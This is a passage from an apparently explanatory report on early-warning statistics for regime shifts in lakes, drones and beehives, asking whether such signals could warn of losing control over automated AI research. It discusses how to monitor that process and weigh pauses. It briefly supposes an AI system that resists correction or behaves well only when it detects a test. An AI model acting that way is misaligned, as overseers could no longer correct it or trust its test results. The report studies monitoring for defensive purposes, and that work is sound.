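Variance needs a little less data. By a similar approximation, detecting its fourfold rise in the same example takes about 35 points per window, or 70 cycles. But variance would also rise if the shocks became larger. The CUSUM described earlier needed only six to nine cycles to detect a one-standard-deviation shift in the average. With one reading per model, a developer has a realistic chance of detecting a change in the average, but very little chance of detecting a change in recovery speed.

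### Why more test prompts don't help

A developer can easily put 100,000 test prompts to each model, which measures that one model's behavior much more precisely than 1,000 prompts would. If a model misbehaves on 2% of prompts, the standard error of its measured misbehavior rate is 0.44 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 0.04 with 100,000.

But autocorrelation between cycles depends on how each model compares with its predecessor. Ten models give nine such comparisons, whether each model answers a hundred prompts or a million. All the answers from one model share the deviation it inherited and any new error its training introduced. Treating 1,000 answers from each of ten models as 10,000 independent observations would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The figure of 46 points already assumes perfect measurement, so using more prompts can't reduce it.

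Hourly logs of a deployed agent don't solve this either, because they record the behavior of only one model, not how deviations pass from one model to the next.

Running the process many times in parallel is more promising. In theory, as Boettiger and Hastings explain, rising variance should be measured across many copies of the same system at the same moment. Analysts slide a window along a single series only because they rarely have copies. An AI developer could run small versions of the self-improvement loop side by side. About 15 independent copies would be enough to detect a fourfold rise in variance between an early cycle and a late one, with the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level. But independence is hard to achieve if the copies all start from the same model and data, and a small loop might not behave like the full one.

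### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a shift is coming within the next year and has a variance alarm as good as the one in the 40-point simulation. At 90% detection and 49% false alarms, the chance that an alarm is right is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.49) ≈ 9%

So the alarm raises the probability from 5% to only 9%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability to 1%. The next table shows how the result depends on the prior (the starting probability) and the method.

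| Method and threshold | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, 90% hits, 49% false alarms | 2% | 9% | 31% |
| Variance, 25% hits, 5% false alarms | 5% | 21% | 56% |
| Model comparison, 61% hits, 5% false alarms | 11% | 39% | 75% |

With a 5% prior and a 90% detection rate, an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if the false alarm rate is below about 4.7%. None of the methods came close to a rate that low on the simulated population.

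Rietkerk and colleagues propose a calculation of this kind for climate tipping points. Climate scientists can base the prior on simulations, ancient climate records and expert opinion. AI developers have no such records, and existing models of the self-improvement loop are too speculative to give a reliable number, so the prior would have to come mainly from expert opinion. The horizon also matters. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a forecast without a time limit can't be tested, because it can always come true later.

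### When a pause is worth it

Whether to act on a 9% chance depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of a needless pause in research, and L the loss that a timely pause would prevent, after subtracting the cost of that pause. If the chance of a shift is p, pausing is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

At 9%, L has to be more than about ten times C. This also shows how to choose the threshold. The table compares four policies for a developer with a 5% prior, using the two variance thresholds from the simulation. Each cost is the excess over what the developer would incur with perfect foresight.

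| Policy | Expected cost | Cheapest when L is |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0.05L | Less than 3.8 times C |
| Pause on a strict alarm (25% hits, 5% false alarms) | 0.0375L + 0.0475C | 3.8 to 13 times C |
| Pause on a sensitive alarm (90% hits, 49% false alarms) | 0.005L + 0.4655C | 13 to 97 times C |
| Pause whatever the monitor shows | 0.95C | More than 97 times C |

The bottom row is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on such a monitor, because a developer who believes the 5% prior shouldn't wait for an alarm if losing control would be hundreds of times worse than a needless pause. With a prior of 0.1%, that last boundary would be about 5,100 times C instead of 97 times C. People who agree about the statistics could therefore still disagree about whether to pause, because their priors differ.

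A common shortcut is to choose the threshold whose point on the ROC curve lies closest to perfect performance. Du Plessis and colleagues describe this rule but also stress the consequences of each kind of error. For the two variance thresholds, the rule always selects the sensitive alarm. With a 5% prior and L at five times C, using that alarm would give a higher expected loss than never pausing.

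Late alarms also have to be counted as misses. Du Plessis and colleagues divide the delay after a warning into the time needed to reach a decision and the time before the action takes effect. If half of the sensitive alarm's hits came too late, using it would be better than never pausing only when L was more than 21 times C, compared with 10 times if every hit came in time. People also stop responding to alarms when false ones are frequent, which the table doesn't account for.

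Instead of pausing at every alarm, developers could first run a less disruptive check, such as a week of extra tests or a manual review of recent code. This would make sense even at a 9% chance of a real shift. If the check separated real shifts from false alarms reasonably well, developers would need to pause far less often.

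## Controlled experiments: lakes, laboratory populations and drones

Simulated systems follow the theory because researchers program them to. Real systems might not, so some researchers have pushed them towards a regime shift on purpose and checked whether the indicators rose in time.

In 2010 the ecologists John Drake and Blaine Griffen gradually reduced the food of some laboratory populations of water fleas and kept it constant for others. Fluctuations in the underfed populations became larger and more persistent. The difference appeared as much as eight generations before the underfed populations could no longer sustain themselves. In the comparison by Boettiger and Hastings, a variance alarm did no better than guessing on 16 counts from one tank in this experiment, so a warning that is visible across a group of populations can evidently be missed in a single one.

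In 2012, Lei Dai and colleagues studied yeast, whose cells cooperate to break down sugar, so a population that becomes too sparse dies out. They diluted the cultures every day, some more than others. Population fluctuations were larger and lasted longer in the cultures closest to collapse. Because the experiment compared cultures at different dilution levels, it showed how these indicators change with distance from the collapse threshold, but not how many days of warning they give.

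### Adding predators to a lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the idea outdoors in Peter Lake, Michigan. Small fish dominated the lake, which had only about 39 adult largemouth bass. Bass eat small fish, small fish eat zooplankton (tiny drifting animals), and zooplankton eat algae, so adding enough bass should reorganise the whole food web. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and another 30 in two batches in the summer of 2009. The bass then bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held roughly 1,300 young bass. A year later, its small fish, zooplankton and algae resembled those of neighbouring Paul Lake, which bass already dominated.

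The researchers measured chlorophyll, a pigment that shows how much algae the water contains, every day in both lakes each summer. For each day they calculated the variance over the previous 28 days and the return rate, roughly the share of a deviation that disappears by the next day. They also tried windows of 14 to 42 days and found the results too noisy below about 20 days. In Peter Lake the return rate fell close to zero for most of July 2009 and again until late July 2010. Its variance was far higher than Paul Lake's for much of the same period.

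The warning came more than a year before the transition was complete, but that is a generous measure of lead time because the food web was already reorganising by July 2009. Carpenter and colleagues describe the signals as visible while the transition was under way. Nobody knows how much notice the signals gave before the transition became hard to stop. The team also compared the lakes' curves without setting an alarm threshold in advance, so the experiment has no hit rate or false alarm rate.

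### What the untreated lake contributed

The researchers could use Paul Lake to rule out other explanations. The two lakes share the same weather and were sampled in the same way, so a hot spell or a faulty method should have affected both. Records from before the experiment also show that, in each year from 2005 to 2007, chlorophyll varied less relative to its average in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake, so Peter Lake was not simply the more erratic of the two.

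An earthen dike separates Peter Lake and Paul Lake. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019) explain in *Time scale of resilience loss* that Paul Lake serves as the reference because its water flows into Peter Lake. Whatever researchers add to Peter Lake therefore doesn't flow into the reference lake.

Later experiments used this comparison to trigger an alarm automatically. Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015), in *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, calculated standard deviation and autocorrelation over 28-day windows and looked for values more than two standard deviations above the reference lake's. They used quickest detection, a sequential test based on the Shiryaev–Roberts rule.

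Suppose the untreated lake's indicator follows a bell curve, and the test looks for one centred two standard deviations higher. If the treated lake's indicator is z standard deviations above the untreated lake's average, the log-likelihood ratio for that day is

ℓ = 2z − 2

Evidence for a change grows whenever z is above 1. If z equals 2 for three days in a row, the Shiryaev–Roberts total rises from 0 to 7, then 62, then 465, so a monitor with an alarm level of 100 would go off on the third day.

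Those three days are much weaker evidence than the total suggests, because the 28-day windows overlap. A single odd week in the treated lake could keep z high long enough to cause an alarm. Comparing with the reference lake protects against odd weeks only when they affect both lakes.

### Fertilising lakes until algae bloomed

In these later experiments the researchers added nitrogen and phosphorus to cause blooms of cyanobacteria, which can be toxic. In one summer they gave Peter Lake and Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown, the same daily dose per square metre. Both indicators rose in Peter Lake within about two weeks of the first dose, more than 55 days before it bloomed on day 70. Autocorrelation in Tuesday Lake also rose after about two weeks, but no cyanobacterial bloom followed, and standard deviation did not rise significantly until 80 days after fertilisation.

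Carpenter and colleagues count this as two correct forecasts because they interpret the two indicators together. An analyst who acted on autocorrelation alone would have raised a false alarm in Tuesday Lake.

The choice of rule also matters for the largest set of results. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* (2018) covers six nutrient additions, each to one lake in one year. Blooms followed five of them, and each time at least one indicator gave a warning before chlorophyll peaked. The warnings came 1 to 57 days before a bloom.

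Requiring only one indicator to signal makes a successful warning more likely, but it also makes false alarms more likely, as repeated testing does. Only one lake-year did not end in a bloom, which is too few to estimate how much the false alarm rate rises. The lead times are also hard to use, because a manager who gets an alarm doesn't know whether the bloom is one day or eight weeks away.

*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017), an earlier conference version of the analysis, reported a warning in all but one instance and lead times of up to 61 days. The small differences between the two versions suggest that the results depend somewhat on how analysts process the data. The conference version also found more warning signals before larger blooms, which is encouraging because the worst cases would be the easiest to detect.

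Researchers can also look for patterns across a lake at one moment instead of over time. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that variance and correlation between neighbouring places rose before an induced bloom but did not discernibly change in an unfertilised lake. Not every indicator works every time. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* compares standard deviation and autocorrelation, each measured across space and over time, during another fertilisation, and singles out standard deviation over time as having given advance warning.

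### Stopping when the alarm sounded

In 2015 a team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia tested whether people could act on a warning in time. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes how the team set the alarm boundaries in advance and used two comparison lakes, one left unfertilised and the other fertilised continuously.

Peter Lake was again the test case. According to Batt and colleagues, fertilisation began on June 1 at 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, or about 80 grams a day for the whole lake. Automatic sensors measured the algae every five minutes. On June 29, after the indicators had crossed the boundaries, the team stopped adding nutrients.

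Samarrai (2017), in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, reports that algal growth quickly declined until conditions resembled those in the unfertilised lake, while a large bloom formed in the lake still receiving nutrients. Pace said the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

This is the best evidence that an alarm can be early enough to be useful, but it comes from one lake in one summer. The team might have done just as well by deciding in advance to stop the fertiliser after four weeks. To show that the alarm improved the timing, researchers would need to compare it with a fixed schedule across many lakes. Pace also thought it would be better to limit nutrients from the start than to rely on warnings.

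Batt and colleagues tested whether the result depended on measurement frequency. They combined the five-minute readings into increasingly coarse series and found that autocorrelation followed a similar course across time scales. They also point out that this kind of bloom resembles a Hopf bifurcation more than a fold, though the alarm worked without anyone having to determine which it was.

### Drones with damaged propellers

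Engineers at Delft University of Technology and ecologists at Wageningen University have applied the same idea to machines that constantly correct themselves. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues trimmed the propeller blades of a small quadcopter. The drone consistently shot upwards out of control with 30% damage to one propeller, but did so only occasionally, under demanding conditions, with 15% damage. With 10% damage, it still followed its course closely.

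The team completed 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 without damage, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15%. The drone recorded the speed of each rotor, and the researchers calculated lag-1 autocorrelation over windows of 0.6 seconds, then took the median for each rotor in each flight. A median from a damaged flight was higher than one from an undamaged flight with probability 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%.

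These probabilities are AUCs, so 0.59 is only a little better than guessing. If both sets of values followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate would detect about 9% of cases at 10% damage and 26% at 15%. The real curves were wider for damaged flights, so these figures are rough. Most of the increase came from the damaged rotor. The researchers included the three healthy ones because an operator usually wouldn't know which rotor was damaged, but this weakened the signal. Leaving out flights that crashed may have weakened it further.

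The published ranges, 0.54 to 0.63 for 10% damage and 0.72 to 0.80 for 15% damage, are probably too narrow. The analysis treats the four rotors in a flight as independent, although they share the same wind, battery and manoeuvres. If the rotors were perfectly correlated, the ranges would be about twice as wide. The lower end would then be near 0.5 for 10% damage but still well above it for 15%.

The indicator also detected differences nobody had planned to study. Damage to the rear propellers raised autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones, most likely because the battery was near the back and made the rear rotors work harder. A second drone, with different control software and a human pilot, could hover with 55% damage. Its autocorrelation also rose with damage, but the software had changed the threshold.

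van Beers and colleagues are open about the method's limits. It needs a record of healthy flight for comparison, and if the supposedly healthy drone is already close to instability, it may crash before the indicator changes noticeably. The indicator doesn't reveal how far away the threshold is or what is causing the problem. Choosing a variable that responds is also an unsolved problem in many systems.

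"Loss of control" in this work means physical instability, in which a small disturbance grows until the drone can no longer hold its course, even though each part is either working as designed or worn out. Loss of control over an AI system could involve a similar breakdown if people's corrections came too late or did more harm than good. But it could also involve a system that resists correction or behaves well only when it detects a test. The drones did neither, so their results provide no evidence about that kind of failure.

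### Forecasting instability in healthy drones

Delays in a drone's control system can also make it unstable, even if it is undamaged. Similarly, when a shower takes a few seconds to change temperature, an impatient person keeps turning the tap, overshoots and then overcorrects the other way.

In July 2026 the Delft team published a follow-up, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026). They used flights in which two drones spun so fast that motor delay made them wobble and crash, and flights in which two others suddenly flew away upwards. For the spinning drones, they defined loss of control as the moment the drone tilted more than 90 degrees.

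The forecaster works in four steps:

1. It calculates the autocorrelation of differences in rotor speed, as before.
2. It compares recent values with two patterns, one from normal flight and one expected near loss of control.
3. It does this over three windows. For one drone, these lasted 0.3, 1 and 1.5 seconds. The shortest window usually reacts first, because old, normal data make up less of it.
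4. When the shorter windows have reacted, it estimates when the longest will do so, and treats that as the moment of loss of control.

The second pattern can come from theory instead of real crashes. For one of the spinning drones, the team assumed that autocorrelation would lie between 0.9 and 1, as the theory predicts, and the forecaster classified the flights equally well. The forecaster also worked on the two drones that flew away, after the team supplied records of their normal flight and, for one of them, shortened two of the windows.

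| Drone | Type of failure | Failures detected | False alarms on normal flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 | Fast spin | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 |
| CineGo | Fast spin | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 |
| SuperKnight5 | Flyaway outdoors | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| DamselFly | Flyaway indoors | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 |
| Total | | 90 of 91 | 5 of 31 |

In the one failure not counted as detected, the alarm sounded before the dangerous manoeuvre began. False alarms occurred on 16% of the 31 normal flights, but with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 33%.

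The forecasts gave up to 0.9 seconds' notice. On the smallest drone the average was about 0.44 seconds, and the timing errors typically varied by about half a second, so the forecaster was much better at predicting that control would be lost than at predicting when. That drone's controller acts 4,000 times a second, so it could make about 1,760 corrections in 0.44 seconds. van Beers and colleagues argue that this is enough to prevent a crash, but they have not yet tested it by connecting the forecaster to a controller.

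### Would an AI research programme meet the same conditions?

The researchers in these successful experiments shared several advantages. They knew what was pushing the system, collected data much faster than it changed, had a normal system for comparison and measured a variable that responded early. Carpenter and colleagues say their food-web experiment created "ideal conditions" for detecting a warning, and they expect the method to struggle if conditions change too fast or measurement errors are large.

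Nobody knows what would push automated research towards loss of control. The models' abilities, the share of work they do and the amount of unreviewed code have been rising together, so a developer could not tell from an alarm which of them to reduce. Pace's team, by contrast, only had to stop adding fertiliser to the lake. A developer could also shut agents down quickly, as OpenAI did in July 2026, but that would not immediately restore the skills of engineers who had stopped reading code. To study a known cause, a developer could reduce human review in small steps on an isolated project and watch how the indicators respond.

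Only data collected within a single model's working life are dense enough for these methods. With one reading per model and four models a year, it would take seven years to fill the lakes' 28-point window and 75 years to fill the drones' 300-point window. Agents' activity logs suit the drone approach quite well, because people and agents form a feedback loop. Each new fault disturbs the loop, and the time needed to correct it is the recovery time, which might lengthen well before corrections stopped working. This is an inference from the drone results, and nobody has shown that such a loop has a threshold.

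A comparison system would be easier to arrange than either of these. A developer could keep an older model unchanged and give it a sample of the new model's tasks. The older model would be a better reference than another company, because companies copy one another's methods and may automate at the same pace. If the monitors flagged both models more often, the likely cause would be harder tasks or a more sensitive monitor. If they flagged only the new model more often, the most likely cause would be the model itself. Changes to newer models could not affect the older one, just as changes downstream could not affect Paul Lake. But the comparison could not show whether the staff who supervise both models had become less vigilant. To detect that, the developer would need a separate team whose level of automation stayed the same.

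Choosing which variable to monitor may be the hardest part. Carpenter's team chose chlorophyll using earlier experiments on the same lakes and a model fitted to Peter Lake. The drone researchers chose rotor speed because it reflects both the controller's commands and the machine's response, and they recommend looking for similar variables in other systems. In AI research the closest match is the log of human corrections to agents' work. But tired or trusting reviewers may stop making corrections, whereas a drone's controller keeps issuing them thousands of times a second however badly the flight is going. To keep the log meaningful, a developer could plant known faults at a constant rate and record how many the reviewers catch and how quickly.

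## Field records in ecology: how often the alarms were right

Ecologists who monitor a lake for decades often don't know what is pushing it towards a shift, unlike the researchers who fertilised lakes and damaged drones. Several teams have checked long field records to see whether variance and autocorrelation rose before large changes, and how often they rose when no change followed.

### Alarms in 126 long records

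Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, analysed 126 abundance records for 55 kinds of organism, from microscopic algae to seabirds. The records came from English lakes, a Scottish loch and the North Sea, and averaged 39 years.

The team fitted a smooth curve to the yearly values in each record and marked a turning point wherever the trend switched between rising, falling and flat. They then calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving window that covered a quarter of the record. An alarm was any point where either measure began a significant rise or stopped rising, and the team counted it as right if a turning point followed within ten years.

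| Outcome | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, then a turning point | 16 (9%) | 19 (13%) |
| Alarm, no turning point | 90 (53%) | 72 (47%) |
| Turning point, no alarm | 64 (38%) | 61 (40%) |
| Total cases | 170 | 152 |

Each percentage is a share of the cases that involved an alarm, a turning point or both. The counts leave out periods with neither, so 53% is not a false alarm rate in the sense used earlier, and they are not enough to calculate an AUC. Only 16 of the 106 variance alarms (15%) and 19 of the 91 autocorrelation alarms (21%) were right. The hit rates were 20% for variance and 24% for autocorrelation.

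Alarms placed at random might have done as well. There were 161 variance alarms in 4,926 years of records, about one every 31 years. By a rough calculation, between a fifth and a third of randomly chosen ten-year stretches would contain at least one alarm, depending on how closely the alarms cluster.

Burthe and colleagues tested this more formally on the 35 records that had turning points, by comparing the real turning points with randomly placed ones. Alarms and turning points were significantly linked in only two records, about the number expected by chance at the usual 5% level. One was the record for pike in Windermere, where variance changed in 1979 and the turning point came in 1990, too late for the alarm to count as a hit in the table.

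Some features of the design may have made the indicators look worse than they are. A single rise in variance could produce two false alarms, one when it started and one when it stopped. The team also filled gaps in 85 of the records by interpolation, which can distort autocorrelation. And a turning point could be a gentle bend in a population trend, far milder than a regime shift. The gentle bends are a weaker explanation for the poor results than they seem, because Kéfi's grazing model showed that the indicators should also rise before some smooth changes.

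The records also involved a trade-off between clear turning points and frequent sampling. Turning points appeared in 91% of the records for top predators but only 19% of those for algae. Many predator records, however, had just one count a year, too few to measure variance well. Researchers sampled algae every week or two, but algae numbers were often too erratic to show a clear turning point.

### Five lakes with known shifts

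In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues avoided the problem of gentle bends by choosing five lakes in Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States where ecologists had documented a sudden, lasting shift and had a good idea of the mechanism. They took 14 variables from these lakes, such as algal biomass. Two of the variables had shifted twice, which gave 16 records that ended just before a shift.

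The four indicators tracked were autocorrelation, standard deviation, the density ratio (how strong slow fluctuations are compared with fast ones) and skewness (how lopsided the fluctuations are).

| Indicator | Records with the expected trend |
|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 10 of 16 |
| Density ratio | 10 of 16 |
| Standard deviation | 9 of 16 |
| Skewness | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 36 of 64 |

Coin tosses would have matched expectations in about 32 of 64 cases. At least one indicator behaved as expected in 14 of the 16 records. The density ratio rose in the same ten records as autocorrelation, so there were in effect only three separate indicators. Tossing three coins per record would also give, on average, at least one head in 14 of the 16 records.

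Some researchers regard a joint rise in autocorrelation and standard deviation as the minimum evidence for an approaching transition. The two rose together in 5 of the 16 records, slightly fewer than the 5.6 we would expect if they were unrelated. Only 3 of the 64 trends were statistically significant for more than half of the window lengths tried.

Gsell and colleagues tested how early a warning might have come by shortening each record one year at a time and repeating the analysis. In 17 instances the expected trend remained even at the minimum length of three years. This could mean that the lake had long been unstable, but a manager cannot decide when to act from an indicator that trends the same way throughout the record. The study also had no comparison lakes that stayed the same, so it could not measure how often such trends appear when no change is coming.

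### Classifying the shifts first

The indicators might still have failed because the shifts were of the wrong kind. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tried to settle this by classifying each shift before testing the alarms. They used nine lakes in Europe, Asia and North America, with two records per lake: the total density of phytoplankton (drifting algae and similar organisms) and of zooplankton. They put each record through three checks:

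1. They plotted density against time and looked for an abrupt break.
2. They plotted density against a combined measure of water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. A critical transition should show a break here too, and the two branches should overlap, because the lake can hold different amounts of plankton under the same conditions.
3. They checked whether the densities clustered around two separate values.

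Only four of the 18 records qualified as critical transitions, each in a different lake: zooplankton in Lakes Kasumigaura and Monona, and phytoplankton in Lakes Kinneret and Washington. Lake Mendota's zooplankton changed abruptly over time, but the team found no matching break when they plotted density against conditions. Lake Washington's zooplankton also shifted suddenly but did not meet the criteria for a critical transition.

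O'Brien and colleagues call their labels a "best guess", and the labels could be wrong in either direction. The checks can miss a real critical transition because the overlap between branches shows up only if conditions ease again after the shift. A steep but reversible response can also look much like a critical transition.

They then tested the alarms on 286 records of individual plankton genera, 44 from the groups that had gone through a critical transition and 242 from the rest. They cut each record off before any shift. They also tried 16 ways of removing trends and seasonal cycles, and for each alarm kept the one that worked best on the lakes with transitions. Nobody monitoring a live system could choose this way, so the results probably overstate how well the alarms would work in live use.

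Some of the methods used a rolling window. Others used an expanding window, so they kept all earlier data and raised an alarm when the indicator rose two standard deviations above its past average. The team applied both kinds to one genus at a time and to many genera together. They also tested EWSNet, the neural network that Deb's team trained on simulated transitions. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct classification, with 95% credible intervals where the paper reports them.

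| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Many genera, expanding window | 59% (38–77%) | 71% (47–87%) |
| One genus, expanding window | 57% (37–75%) | 67% (45–84%) |
| Many genera, rolling window | Not clearly different from 50% | Not clearly different from 50% |
| One genus, rolling window | Not clearly different from 50% | 29% (14–51%) |
| EWSNet | About 41% | About 41% |

Every interval includes 50%, so even the best methods might have done no better than chance. The standard procedure in this field, a rolling window applied to one variable, did worst on yearly data.

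EWSNet's average combines two versions that failed in opposite ways. The version trained on unscaled data detected 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data but raised false alarms on 80% of the records with no approaching transition. The version trained on data rescaled to a common range detected only 12% of the transitions and raised false alarms on 23% of the other records. If a developer put the chance of a shift at 5% beforehand, an alarm from the first version would raise that estimate to just under 6%.

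The most consistent single indicator was based on the combination of genera with the most persistent fluctuations. On yearly data it had a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 48%, so an alarm would raise the same 5% prior probability to about 7%.

EWSNet's developers recommend retraining it on data that resemble the system of interest, but O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did not, because they wanted to test it as a general tool. Their labels are another weakness, because they counted a genus as approaching a transition if its group as a whole was, even though some genera may barely respond. Both choices could have made the methods look worse, but a manager without a detailed model of the lake would have to make similar ones.

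### Three questions about a beehive

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) separately examines three ways a warning signal can fail. The system may be unable to produce the signal, the signal may be undetectable in the data people can realistically collect, or a detected signal may not distinguish colonies that are about to collapse from those that aren't.

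An individual bee probably can switch suddenly between separate healthy and sick states, because pathogens weaken its immunity and weaker immunity lets pathogens multiply. But every reliable way to measure a bee's health kills the bee, so nobody can follow its recovery from small disturbances.

For a colony, the team used a published model with H bees working in the hive and F foragers outside it:

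dH/dt = L(H + F)/(w + H + F) − H(α − σF/(H + F))

dF/dt = H(α − σF/(H + F)) − mF

L is the number of eggs the queen lays per day, and w sets how large the colony must be to raise most of them. Hive bees become foragers at a rate of up to α, and σ sets how strongly existing foragers slow this change. Foragers die at rate m. With the published values, the colony dies out once m reaches about 0.355 per day, when the average forager survives less than three days.

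This is a transcritical bifurcation, in which the colony shrinks smoothly to nothing. The next table comes from solving the equations at three death rates.

| Forager death rate, per day | Colony size | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7,400 bees | 75 days |
| 0.30 | 3,300 bees | 130 days |
| 0.35 | 260 bees | 1,300 days |

Recovery does slow down, so the signal can exist. (The paper's figures for this range imply recovery times of 13 to 18 days, which don't fit its equations, because the recovery time must become infinite at the collapse point.) But the colony also loses 96% of its bees over the same range, so a beekeeper who could count them would have little need for a statistical warning.

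Proverbio and colleagues tested whether the signal was detectable by adding random noise and simulating the colony at ten death rates. They calculated variance and autocorrelation at each rate and tested whether the ten values rose in order. With a year of data per rate, neither indicator gave a lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. They needed about 1,600 days of data at each rate, and because they simulated each rate separately, that adds up to nearly 44 years.

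The recovery times explain why more frequent readings didn't help. A year covers about five recovery times at the lowest death rate in the table and less than a third of one at the highest. Even with thermometer readings every few minutes, a year of data is too short to show how a disturbance fades over several years.

The team then tried to predict collapse in ten real hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five were infested with *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, and five had been treated for it. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and the other six survived. A sensor recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Healthy bees keep their hive near 35 °C in summer, so an unstable or falling temperature might reveal a weakening colony.

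The researchers removed slow trends from the temperature record, calculated each indicator from all the data up to that day, and measured its trend with Kendall's tau.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but also in those that survived. Mean temperature was slightly better at distinguishing the two groups. This fits the model, in which the average declines steadily until collapse.

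But with only four collapses and six survivors, an uninformative indicator would typically have an AUC between about 0.3 and 0.7, and all six AUCs are in that range. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that mean temperature works or that variance is actively misleading, and it rules out only very good performance.

The alarm dates show that a slightly better AUC can mean little in practice. For mean temperature, the researchers chose the threshold with the best trade-off between hits and false alarms, then looked for the first date when the trend stayed above it for at least five days. With daily averages, this alarm sounded in two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six that survived. With 20-minute readings, it sounded in all ten. The treated hives had received their first dose in August, regardless of temperature, and none collapsed.

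Hive temperature was also a poor measure of colony strength. It stayed stable in some hives that were losing bees and dropped in others where the number of bees held steady or grew. Nine of the ten hives, both sick and healthy, had an abrupt temperature change in October because winter was coming. Some jumps in the indicators coincided with people handling the sensors. The temperature fluctuations were already highly persistent before the colonies weakened, so autocorrelation could rise only a little.

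In automated research, a warning signal might exist but take decades to detect with one reading per model. Without past cases of loss of control, nobody can test whether the signal predicts it.

### Why the published record looks better

Results in the wider literature are much more favourable. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, screened 887 publications and found 229 that had applied early warning signals to real data. Results were positive in 67.8% of the studies, mixed in 24.7%, inconclusive in 4.8% and negative in 3.4%.

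But a result counts as positive here if the paper reported a warning, whether or not the warning would have been right in most cases or the researchers checked how often it occurred without a shift. A study of one lake would count as a success if variance rose before the lake changed. So the 67.8% is not a hit rate and cannot be compared with the figures from Burthe's or O'Brien's team.

Dakos and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Journals tend to prefer positive results. Most of the studies looked back at known tipping points, which introduces the selection bias described earlier. About a fifth used laboratory experiments, where researchers can control the noise and push the system slowly in one direction. Different teams also used different tests and significance levels to decide what counted as a warning.

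Ecology had the most negative results, while the physical and social sciences had none. Every negative result involved indicators based on critical slowing down. Indicators designed for a particular system did better. For example, "dynamic network biomarkers", which medical researchers use to study the onset of diseases such as cancer, always had positive results.

That could mean specialised indicators are better, or that researchers who design an indicator for one disease rarely publish its failures. Of the 65 kinds of indicator in the review, 44 appeared in only one study. The widely used ones, including variance and autocorrelation, had every kind of result, as we would expect if repeated testing exposes weaknesses.

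### The dispute over the failures

Few of the researchers involved now defend variance and autocorrelation as general predictors. Vasilis Dakos, who led the 2024 review, is also an author of Gsell's critical study. Marten Scheffer, whose 2009 review made the idea popular, responded to that study in Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University. He said that chance always plays a part in a shift, so nobody can predict one, but that researchers can measure whether a system is losing vitality. His group had therefore started to call the statistics "indicators of resilience".

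Researchers disagree about why the field tests failed and what might still work. One explanation is that the tests used the wrong kind of change. In *Early warning indicators in aquatic ecosystems*, a commentary on Burthe's study, Craig Allen and Hannah Birge ask whether the turning points were real regime shifts and whether the species counts were closely related to the processes behind those changes. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also question the theory, because critical slowing down in physics is a feature of continuous transitions. Its link to the sudden shifts that worry ecologists is therefore less direct than the usual comparison suggests.

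This explanation fits Burthe's study well, but the later ones less well. Gsell's team picked lakes with documented shifts and plausible mechanisms, yet the indicators did little better than chance. O'Brien's team scored the methods on transitions that met strict criteria and still found no reliable method. Some of those transitions may have been mislabeled, but anyone defending the methods this way would have to argue that most of them were.

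Defenders also blame infrequent sampling. Gsell told Resource that weekly or fortnightly samples make robust indicators hard to find, and hoped that new equipment taking daily or hourly readings would help. The whole-lake experiments, which used daily or more frequent measurements, give this some support. Gsell's own study found no relationship between sampling interval and success, but it compared only fortnightly and monthly data. The beehive simulations suggest that the length of the record can matter more than the interval between readings.

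A third explanation is that real systems face several pressures at once. The Amazon has had three "1-in-100-year" droughts since 2005, and shocks like these can raise variance on their own. Dakos and colleagues suggest calculating the same indicators for the outside pressure. If rainfall has also become more variable, the increased variance in the forest may only reflect that. But this check fails when the system influences the pressure, as the Amazon does by recycling its own rain.

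An AI developer could similarly check the tasks given to agents. If the tasks' difficulty had started to fluctuate more, a more erratic error rate might be harmless. But once AI systems choose much of the work themselves, the tasks would no longer be an independent outside pressure, and the check would have the same problem as it does in the Amazon, where the forest influences its own rainfall.

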